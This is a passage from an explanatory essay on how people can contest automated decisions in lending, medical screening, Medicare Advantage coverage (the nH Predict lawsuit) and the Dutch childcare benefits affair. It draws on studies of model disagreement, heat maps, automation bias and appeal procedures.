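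Roth and colleagues nevertheless argue that two people who accept the same data need not be left with conflicting forecasts. Their procedure finds everyone for whom two models' estimates differ substantially, and splits them into two groups by which model's estimate is higher. It then compares the estimates with the actual outcomes in each group. Suppose network A gives 200 past borrowers an average 60 per cent chance of repaying, network B gives them 80 per cent, and 75 per cent of them repaid. A's estimates are on average 15 points too low, so the procedure raises them all by 15 points, which reduces A's average squared error within the group by 0.15² = 0.0225. The procedure then compares the models again. Each correction removes at least a certain amount of error, so after a limited number of rounds the models must give similar estimates for almost everyone.

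If two of the bank's networks disagree strongly about many people, the applicant can also argue that at least one of them could be better, because their disagreement shows how to improve it. Roth and colleagues explain that multiplicity persists in practice because developers choose among models of one type, and a corrected model may not be of that type.

Lenders would find the procedure difficult to apply, though. It requires repayment records, which the bank lacks for people it refused, and those may be just the people the networks disagree about. The procedure also guarantees that the networks agree, not that they are right, so the improved networks might all refuse the applicant by mistake. For the few people about whom the networks still differ, Roth and colleagues suggest a panel of experts or the most favourable forecast, which is practical for an institution if such cases are rare.

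### Evidence the model never considered

Even if all ten networks give the correct output for the three facts they use, the bank might still be wrong to refuse the applicant. Suppose her brother offers to guarantee the loan. The network has no input for a guarantor, so her score stays at −1. But if she has a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and her brother would pay in 90 per cent of the cases in which she doesn't, the bank's chance of getting its money back is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, far above a cutoff of 80 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, because it changes the correct decision without showing any error in the data or the model.

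A signed contract for a better-paid job is easier to use as evidence than a guarantor, because the bank can enter the new income and run the network again. The bank usually has no figures for a guarantor, so the applicant has to explain why having one matters, and the outcome depends on negotiation. Even good evidence doesn't prove that she would repay, and some wrong refusals can't be corrected at the time. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who looks hopeless on all the evidence but would have repaid after winning the lottery.

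They justify this kind of challenge with the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are the best possible for the facts used. The proof works for a cutoff of 50 per cent but not for every cutoff. Suppose that 85 of 100 similar applicants would repay, and the bank's cutoff is 80 per cent. It lends to all of them and makes 15 mistakes. A new fact then divides the applicants into two groups of 50, with 47 who would repay in the first and 38 in the second. The bank now refuses the second group, because only 76 per cent of them would repay. It makes 41 mistakes, by lending to 3 people who won't repay and refusing 38 who would.

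The bank is still better off. With the costs used above, its mistakes cost it 15 × 400 = 6,000 euros before and 3 × 400 + 38 × 100 = 5,000 euros after. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, as the framework requires, but it can also lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid. An applicant with a guarantor gains from being heard, but applicants as a group may not gain if the bank starts to collect the same fact about everybody.

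### Is she entitled to this evidence?

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all of it. Someone who has the right to contest an automated decision and state her view should be able to submit new facts. They read the right to an explanation as covering anything that helps people understand the decision, including what-if access and the disagreement among models. They also cite the regulation's preamble, under which organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

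The argument is strong for personal data, which people can already inspect and have corrected, and for additional facts. What-if access has some support, because the Court of Justice suggested that companies could explain how different data would have changed the result. The argument is weakest for information about other models. A count of the networks that give a different result looks much like information about a model's scientific soundness, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since excluded from the right. In Germany, the new duty to explain how meaningful a particular score is may be a better basis for requesting such a count.

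Frohnapfel and colleagues instead point to the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons". They suggest conflict ratios as one way to do so. However, the full phrase is "for specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. The documentation also goes to authorities and the organisations that use the system, so the loan applicant wouldn't receive it.

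Decision makers would take on more work and risk. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a bank would have to train several models that all meet its standards of fairness and accountability, might reveal business secrets, and would have to answer everyone who sends in new facts. An expert who could ask unlimited what-if queries could reconstruct the loan formula from the answers. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of queries, which also protects the people in the training data, and they want case workers to help applicants choose queries well. They add that well-off people can more easily exploit what they learn about a model, for instance by changing their circumstances to suit it.

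Some of these difficulties are smaller than they seem. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that small sets of varied models captured most of the conflict, at least for decision trees. A bank could train such a set together with its main model and store it before anyone applies, which would also keep either side from later choosing models that suit it. A benefits office that rents a large language model can't retrain it, and would have to rely on correct data and additional evidence.

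In reply to the objection about cost, Freiesleben and colleagues say that an organisation that can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This is reasonable for a mortgage or a welfare benefit. For a phone contract of ten euros a month, it may be reasonable to expect only that the organisation checks the customer's data and reads whatever they send in.

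## Contesting a medical decision or a refusal of care

A patient who doubts a diagnosis can often get evidence that the loan applicant can't. Another radiologist can read the same scan, and a biopsy can show whether a shadow is a tumour. An insurer that refuses to pay for her care is more like the bank than like her doctor, because refusing saves it money.

### What a screening trial can tell one woman

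A patient who asks whether a network read her scan correctly will probably hear how well the network works for patients in general. Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from Sweden, where Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a network first estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, with the network's findings as an aid.

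Screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the group with AI and 73.8 per cent in the group without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of them per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, readers in both groups cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer.

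Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, a hospital has good grounds to attribute the higher detection rate to how the scans were read. It is less clear whether every additional diagnosis helped. Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while 82 and 93 appeared later. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within the follow-up period. Some may have been dangerous tumours that radiologists caught years early, and others may never have caused harm.

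These figures give the odds for an individual woman. If the readers using AI recalled her for further tests, she had a roughly 30 per cent chance of having cancer. If they cleared her, she had about a 1 in 630 chance of being diagnosed before the next screening round. She can't learn from the trial whether she is the one in 630. Even a later diagnosis wouldn't prove that anyone had misread her scan, because the tumour may not have been visible at the time.

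The network's score for a woman's scan is evidence of whether she has breast cancer, but it isn't conclusive. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined the scores that an AI system gave to 1,254 breast cancers. The system gave 1,002 of them the highest of ten scores and 26 the lowest. Radiologists had found three of those 26 at screening. If a programme sends low-scoring scans to only one radiologist, a woman whose cancer got a low score depends on that radiologist to notice it.

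AI support can also help one patient and harm another. In an experiment reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They also cleared 86 per cent of the healthy women with AI, compared with 67 per cent without it. Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening, so the net loss may not occur there. But even if AI helps a screening programme find more cancers overall, its radiologists can miss some they would have found on their own.

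### Heat maps on chest X-rays

A hospital might offer a heat map to explain a particular reading of a scan. Radiologists can check the map by marking the disease on the scan themselves and comparing the two, which isn't possible for a credit score.

In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on X-rays with marked areas of collapsed lung or pneumonia. A map scored higher if it highlighted diseased pixels without highlighting healthy ones, and a perfect score was 1. For collapsed lungs, the maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to locate it scored 0.596. In a test that randomised the networks' weights, five methods failed on collapsed lungs and two on pneumonia. Other tests compared the maps from networks trained separately for the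 same task. Every method failed at least one of the team's tests.

In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and three others marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best, but its maps overlapped with the outlines 24 per cent less than the human marks did, and 76 per cent less for lung lesions. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, where a doctor would most want help.

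When a map doesn't match a radiologist's outline, the map may be wrong about a network that used the right area, or it may be right about a network that used something else, such as a hospital's tag on the film. Comparing the map with the outline doesn't show which is true, so both experiments mainly measured whether the maps help a doctor find the disease.

Jiajin Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness in 2024 by altering X-rays very slightly and checking whether the heat map changed when the prediction did. On a scale where 1 means the two always change together, none of the seven methods exceeded 0.25. They also made a commercial prototype less accurate without changing its heat maps, so a doctor could see a plausible map beside a wrong prediction. Two radiologists who looked for the altered images correctly identified fewer than 45 per cent of them.

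### Do explanations protect patients from a biased model?

A doctor who knows the patient might still notice that a heat map makes no sense and ignore the prediction. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

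Without AI, the participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The predictions changed this as follows:

| Predictions shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| From a biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Yet showing the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so better training might help. Clinicians may also take more care with real patients than in an online survey. But the experiment gives hospitals no reason to treat heat maps as a safeguard.

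Drew Prinster and colleagues found in 2024 that marking the suspicious area on a patient's chest X-ray helped physicians accept correct AI advice but not reject incorrect advice. They showed 220 physicians X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some explanations marked the suspicious area, while others compared the X-ray with typical images of the disease. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked area were right 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for those who saw the comparison. When the advice was incorrect, they were right 23.6 per cent of the time, against 26.1 per cent.

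### Trials or reasons?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. In their example, the bright area of a heat map for pneumonia may contain a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart and part of an artery. The map doesn't show which of these the network used, or whether it used a texture that came from the scanner. The doctor assumes it used whatever would make medical sense, and may trust the network more as a result. Ghassemi and colleagues would have only developers use explanations, to look for faults, and have hospitals rely on thorough testing. London's argument from accuracy leads to much the same advice.

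The experiments above support their criticism of heat maps. Their remedy helps a hospital decide whether to use a system, but it does much less for a patient deciding whether to accept an operation. She needs to know why her doctors think that she in particular has the disease, and a success rate gives her nothing to correct or dispute. For similar reasons, Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving out explainability threatens patients' autonomy.

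Doctors also need to know something about the individual prediction. Suppose a network estimates a patient's risk of heart failure at 40 per cent, and the doctor wants to raise the estimate because the patient is 85. If the network has already used the patient's age, the doctor would count it twice.

Both sides can be right if, as Buijsman proposes, the doctor can give reasons that don't depend on the network, such as a biopsy result. This is harder when the network predicts a future illness, because there is nothing yet to biopsy, or when treatment can't wait for another test. In those cases the doctor should be able to name symptoms or results that support the treatment without relying on the network. If there are none, the patient should know that the recommendation depends on how accurate the system has been for other people.

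### Questions for the doctor

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm asked in 2020 what a patient must be told in order to contest an AI diagnosis. They divided thirteen requirements into four subjects, which a patient can turn into questions:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Use of data | Which scans and records did the system receive? Are they mine, and are they up to date? |
| Possible bias | Did anyone test it on people of my age, sex and ethnic origin, and on this type of scanner? |
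| Performance | How often does it miss this disease, and how often does it raise a false alarm? |
| Division of labour | What did the system do and what did the doctor do? Did the doctor see its result before forming an opinion? |

Ploug and Holm point out that these requirements are weaker than many definitions of explainability and don't force a hospital to accept a less accurate system. A hospital can answer all of these questions about a network that nobody understands. But the answers about bias and performance only describe the system in general. A patient should therefore also ask about her own case, including which findings support the diagnosis apart from the system's output and whether the doctor would recommend the same treatment without that output.

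She can also ask for a second reading by a radiologist who hasn't seen the network's result, since one who has may repeat its mistake. The request is reasonable because *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend two readings for screening mammograms. In a programme like the Swedish one, a woman with a low or intermediate score has had only one reading.

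A second reading for every woman would cause many false alarms, though. Suppose radiologists reread the scans of the roughly 51,900 women whom the readers with AI had cleared in the trial. If they noticed a third of the 82 cancers found later, and wrongly suspected 1.5 per cent of the healthy women, they would find 27 cancers and cause nearly 780 false alarms. Asking for a second reading makes more sense if the patient can give a reason, such as a change since her last scan or poor image quality. A woman who has found a lump should ask for a full examination whatever the screening result was.

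A patient who wants an outside opinion needs the original image files, because a printed report contains only what the first reader noticed. In the EU, patients are entitled to a free first copy of their medical records. The Court of Justice held in October 2023 that they don't have to give a reason, even if they want to sue. American patients can demand copies under federal health privacy rules, usually for a modest fee. Patients don't always know that AI was used in their diagnosis, but doctors in Texas have had to tell them since September 2025.

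Whether the hospital or an insurer must pay for a second reading depends on the country and the policy. If the two radiologists disagree, neither is automatically right, and the patient has a good argument for a further test.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

More than half of the Americans eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65, get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, many need weeks of care in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns naviHealth, which developed a tool to predict how long such care will last. The tool, nH Predict, reportedly compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million other patients.

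Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, recounts that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023. They and other plaintiffs set out their case in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) contains the company's latest response. The court has not yet ruled on any of the central allegations:

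| The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth's position | The court so far |
|---|---|---|
| The tool replaced doctors in decisions to end or refuse cover | Denied | Left open for a later stage |
| The company knew that 90 per cent of the tool's results were wrong | Denied | No finding |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1 per cent of the forecast or face discipline | Denied | No finding, but the company must hand over records on staff incentives and discipline |
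| Staff refused to give patients the tool's reports, calling them proprietary | Denied | No finding |

UnitedHealth admits that Lokken's medical records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that it didn't cover his care after the refusal. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told Becker's the tool only helps inform families and carers about what a patient may need. The spokesperson also said the company bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

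In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (13 February 2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the plaintiffs relied on. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs can try to prove that it used the tool instead. They could win on this point without proving that any forecast was inaccurate. If a doctor did make the decision but got it wrong, UnitedHealth might not have broken this promise.

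UnitedHealth then asked not to disclose anything about other patients until the court had settled whether the tool decided the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents about how the tool works, what its developers wanted to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The plaintiffs won't get the data, rules or source code, so an expert can't rerun a patient's forecast. Elkins didn't consider this material relevant to the claim that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who decides.

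The order also mentions a US Senate report from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the company could have changed other policies in those years, and a refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance, because they wouldn't have paid the same premiums had they known about the tool. On 1 September 2026, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. She also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline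 for asking the court to let the plaintiffs represent all affected members, and December 2027 as the earliest month for a trial, but the September hearing may have led to later dates. A similar suit against Humana over the same tool is also still at the expert-report stage. Those reports were due on 15 October 2026 under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

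### How many refusals are wrong?

The widely quoted error rate of 90 per cent comes from the plaintiffs' claim that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time, not from a measurement of the tool. The plaintiffs make this claim "upon information and belief", which means that they don't yet claim to have proof. They also claim that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, but their source is data on a different kind of insurance, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

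Better figures exist for prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024 (7.7 per cent). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals appealed.

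Out of 1,000 refusals, then, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody reviewed the other 885, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if all 885 were correct, to about 98 per cent, if none were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals can't simply be applied to the other refusals. KFF adds that some appeals may succeed because the first request lacked documents. The figures are still encouraging for a patient with a refusal letter, since most people who appealed got at least part of what they had asked for.

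KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers six large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025. On average, they refused 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. UnitedHealth refused the most, 17 per cent. The earlier refusal figure was 7.7 per cent, but the rise may be largely due to how the figures were calculated. The earlier figure counts every request equally, while the newer one weights insurers by their number of members. This gives more weight to UnitedHealth, which is very large but has few requests per member.

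Neither analysis separates nursing care from other services, because insurers don't have to report that breakdown. The figures also don't cover appeals to outside reviewers when an insurer stops paying for care that has already begun, as Lokken's did. How often those patients win against a forecast from nH Predict is therefore still unknown.

### Rules that require a decision about this patient

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare where these exist. In deciding whether care is necessary, insurers must also consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that an insurer may use a program to predict the length of a stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the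 patient's condition. A California law in force since 2025 similarly forbids the health plans it covers to base decisions solely on data about groups. It also allows only a doctor or another qualified professional to refuse care as unnecessary.

These rules reflect a limit that greater accuracy would not remove. Suppose the tool forecasts 17 days because that was the median stay of similar patients. Half of those patients stayed longer, so even a correctly calculated forecast doesn't show that this patient can go home on day 17. The records may also understate what patients needed, because some may have left when their insurer stopped paying.

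An American patient in a nursing facility has a remedy that the loan applicant lacks. The insurer must give at least two days' notice before it stops paying. She can then appeal to an independent reviewer, the Quality Improvement Organization, until noon on the day before her coverage ends. The insurer must send a detailed explanation with the coverage rule and the facts about her that it relied on, and it must prove that ending coverage is correct. Because this justification must be specific to her, a forecast based on other patients is not enough.

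Her best evidence is a recent note from her doctor or therapist explaining what she still can't do safely, such as getting out of bed or climbing the stairs to her flat, and why she needs trained staff to help. If the insurer argues that she has stopped improving, she can reply that Medicare also covers skilled care that keeps a patient from getting worse, as the government confirmed in a 2013 court settlement. She should also ask who reviewed her file, when that person last received information about her condition, and whether they saw a predicted discharge date. The insurer may withhold the tool's report, but then it can't use the report to meet its burden of proof.

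The reviewer normally decides within about a day of receiving the records. If the patient loses, she can ask the same organisation to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council. In the meantime she has to leave the facility or pay for her stay herself, and she gets the money back only if she wins.

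## Taking the case to a human reviewer

An American patient in a nursing facility can appeal to a reviewer who doesn't work for her insurer, but the loan applicant usually has to start with the bank that refused her. If the refusal was fully automated, EU law lets her demand that an employee reconsider it. Even if she sends a receipt for the 1,000 euros she has already repaid, the employee may just look at the network's score of −1 and refuse her again because of it.

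### What makes a review more than a repeat

The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the refusal. The applicant can't see what powers the reviewer has, but the reviewer's record is a good clue. If he has upheld all of 200 refusals, he probably reverses fewer than 1.5 per cent in the long run, since the probability that someone who reverses 1.5 per cent would uphold 200 in a row is 0.985²⁰⁰, or just under 0.05. If an independent check then finds that 20 of the 200 were wrong, he either can't overrule the network or doesn't dare to.

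The reviewer also has to look at the data behind the score and at whatever the applicant sends him. Running the network again on the old file only produces the same score, −1. A reply that repeats the original reason and doesn't mention her receipt suggests that nobody read the receipt.

An employee who must close 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, too little time to compare a job contract with bank statements. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this point about the people who review Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts. An applicant sees the same problem when she uploads ten pages and receives a refusal minutes later.

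The reviewer should also write down his own view before he sees the score. Without this record, the bank has little evidence that he formed one independently. He will still know that the application was rejected, because applicants don't contest approvals, but the bank can make him less certain by mixing in approved applications.

### How people use a machine's advice

The last condition matters because even experts follow bad advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent.

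Reviewers' tendency to follow an algorithm's advice may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, in which participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert.

People can also notice mistakes if they have other information to compare the advice with. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, probably because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

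Explanations can make people more or less likely to follow an AI's wrong answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. The heat maps in the experiment with American clinicians did little to protect them from biased predictions. But Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and in some of them explanations led people to follow wrong answers less often. This happened when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

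The effort needed to check each kind of evidence probably explains much of this difference. A reviewer can check a recorded debt against a bank statement in a minute, but has no way to check a Shapley value and so can only believe or ignore it.

Having reviewers decide before they see the network's advice helps, but it has drawbacks. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants followed wrong advice less often if they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it than if they got the advice and an explanation straight away. They liked the most effective designs least. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had recorded their own findings first, but they also rejected correct advice more often. Rejecting more correct advice is acceptable when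 reviewing a contested refusal, because the bank already took the network's output into account in its first decision.

Green (2021) goes much further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that provide for such oversight. Those that call for "meaningful" oversight generally require an official who can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other information instead of relying on the algorithm. Green argues that people mostly can't do this, and that explanations may even make them defer to the algorithm more. The requirement then does harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a similar trap that policymakers fall into when they try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human.

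The evidence supports Green on routine sign-off. It is weaker on contested cases, because in most of these experiments nobody challenged the machine's output. A reviewer who has the applicant's receipt has a specific reason to doubt the score. Insurers and public bodies reverse many of the decisions that people appeal, though the appealed cases may be the strongest ones.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

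In the Netherlands, officials checked every file that a model had flagged, and the result was still a disaster. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the account later. From 2013, the tax authorities used a model to choose which applications an official should check by hand. The model compared each application with earlier correct and incorrect ones on several dozen indicators and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. An official always decided whether the family was entitled to the money.

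That official didn't know why the model had chosen the file. The tax authorities confirmed this in writing to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which published its findings in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) therefore calls the model a black box. But training it produced a scorecard that listed the points for each indicator, like the points card in the loan example. The card for May 2018 had a line for Dutch nationality, worth 8 points or −1 depending on the answer, and the head of the benefits department confirmed that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk. The authorities could have shown this card to officials, who would then have known that part of the suspicion came from the applicant's nationality.

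Parents were even worse off. According to Amnesty International, the authorities told them to prove they were entitled to the benefit but refused to say which information was wrong or which document was missing. A missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution could cost a family everything it had received, often tens of thousands of euros. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Families lost their homes, and in January 2021 the government resigned.

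The Benefits Service later examined how its officials had handled the flagged files, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications for childcare and rent benefits. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, so they could disagree with the model and often did. But they often lacked the family's account. In a sample of 100 cases in which the service had stopped childcare benefit, 88 parents had not fully answered a letter asking for documents. The law required the service to send a reminder before stopping the money, but only 6 of the 88 got one.

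People objected to a decision in about 3,700 cases, or 4 per cent of those selected. Among 600 sampled childcare cases, 67 people had objected or asked for a revision, and the service agreed with 46 of them. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of cases with different outcomes, so this isn't the national success rate, but it does show how much a reviewer can miss by reading only the file.

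The study found no sign that officials had treated flagged families more harshly than families selected in other ways. Two outside professors checked its design and results, and the finding seems sound. But it isn't reassuring, because in the comparison group for childcare, only 14 of 197 parents who hadn't fully answered got a reminder. The study also didn't examine whether any decision was right. It seems plausible that the procedure was bad for everyone and that the model sent families without Dutch nationality into it more often. Better explanations of the score would have exposed the use of nationality, but they wouldn't have led officials to send the reminders.

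The service stopped using the model in July 2020. Five years later, the data protection authority still had to press the tax authorities for a plan to check their automated selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

### Explanations that discourage appeals

Few people object, so anything that discourages them further deserves attention. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from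 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among those told how the AI worked and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to respect. People who got an explanation felt that the court took them seriously, and this feeling accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Courts have good reason to want that trust, because someone who understands and accepts a sound ruling avoids months of worry and legal fees.

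But people may also accept an unsound ruling because the court was polite about it. The average intention to appeal can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, 30 of them wrongly, and 60 appeal if they get no explanation. An explanation that reduces the number of appeals to 50 could have either of two effects:

| | Appeals by the 30 with a wrong ruling | Appeals by the 70 with a right ruling |
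|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 18 | 42 |
| Explanation that helps people judge their case | 25 | 25 |
| Explanation that only reassures them | 15 | 35 |

The explanations may have made people less inclined to appeal by reassuring them. Learning how the AI worked in general lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as learning how it had reached this recommendation, although a general description contains nothing about whether this ruling is right. Appealing less after learning that a system is reliable could still be rational if the description is true and the system has been right in similar cases. To separate reassurance from justified trust, researchers could put a mistake into half of the imagined cases and test whether explanations make people more likely to appeal against those rulings.

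An imagined appeal also takes no money or effort. Even with an explanation, the average participant leaned towards appealing, whereas few of the selected Dutch applicants objected. Real cases would be better evidence, but the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) identified no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. Until such evidence exists, a court or bank shouldn't treat a fall in appeals as proof that its explanations work. It should count how many of the remaining appeals succeed and check a sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

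### Every case, appeals only, or an independent body

*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic, Gerke et al., 2023) argues that organisations should concentrate their limited review hours rather than spread them thinly. An algorithm would decide first, and a human expert would review only the decisions that somebody appeals, much as higher courts hear only some cases. The expert could then consider facts that are hard to quantify. The paper's examples are medical and include the allocation of donor organs and fertility treatment.

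Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly, and has 500 hours for reviews. If employees review every refusal, each gets three minutes. If only 4 per cent of people appeal, as in the Dutch case, each appeal gets 75 minutes. But even if all 400 appeals came from people who were wrongly refused and the reviewers made no mistakes, 600 wrong refusals would stand. Reviewing every refusal would do better than that only if employees spotted more than 400 of the 1,000 mistakes at three minutes each. People tend to defer to a score they have little time to check, so this seems unlikely unless the mistakes are obvious, such as a debt entered twice.

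Review on appeal therefore looks like the better use of time, but it works only if people know they can appeal and are able to. A patient who never learns that an algorithm moved her down a waiting list won't appeal. Neither will many people who are ill, poor or unsure of the language. The organisation should tell everyone how to appeal, make appeals free, and review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the error rate among them to within about 5 percentage points. When a family could lose its home, an official should still hear the person affected before the decision takes effect.

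An independent body has no stake in defending the decision and can see patterns that an individual complaint doesn't reveal. In July 2017 the Dutch tax authorities told the data protection authority that they didn't use nationality to select childcare applicants for extra checks. In April 2019, when inspectors came to question staff and demand documents, the head of the benefits department conceded that the tax authorities' statements had been incorrect or incomplete. A parent couldn't have forced that admission by objecting to the decision in her own case. But the inquiry began with a tip-off in April 2017, its report came out three years later, and it didn't decide anybody's benefit. Individual cases need a faster body, such as the United Kingdom's Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints about lenders free of charge and whose decision binds the lender if the customer accepts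 it.

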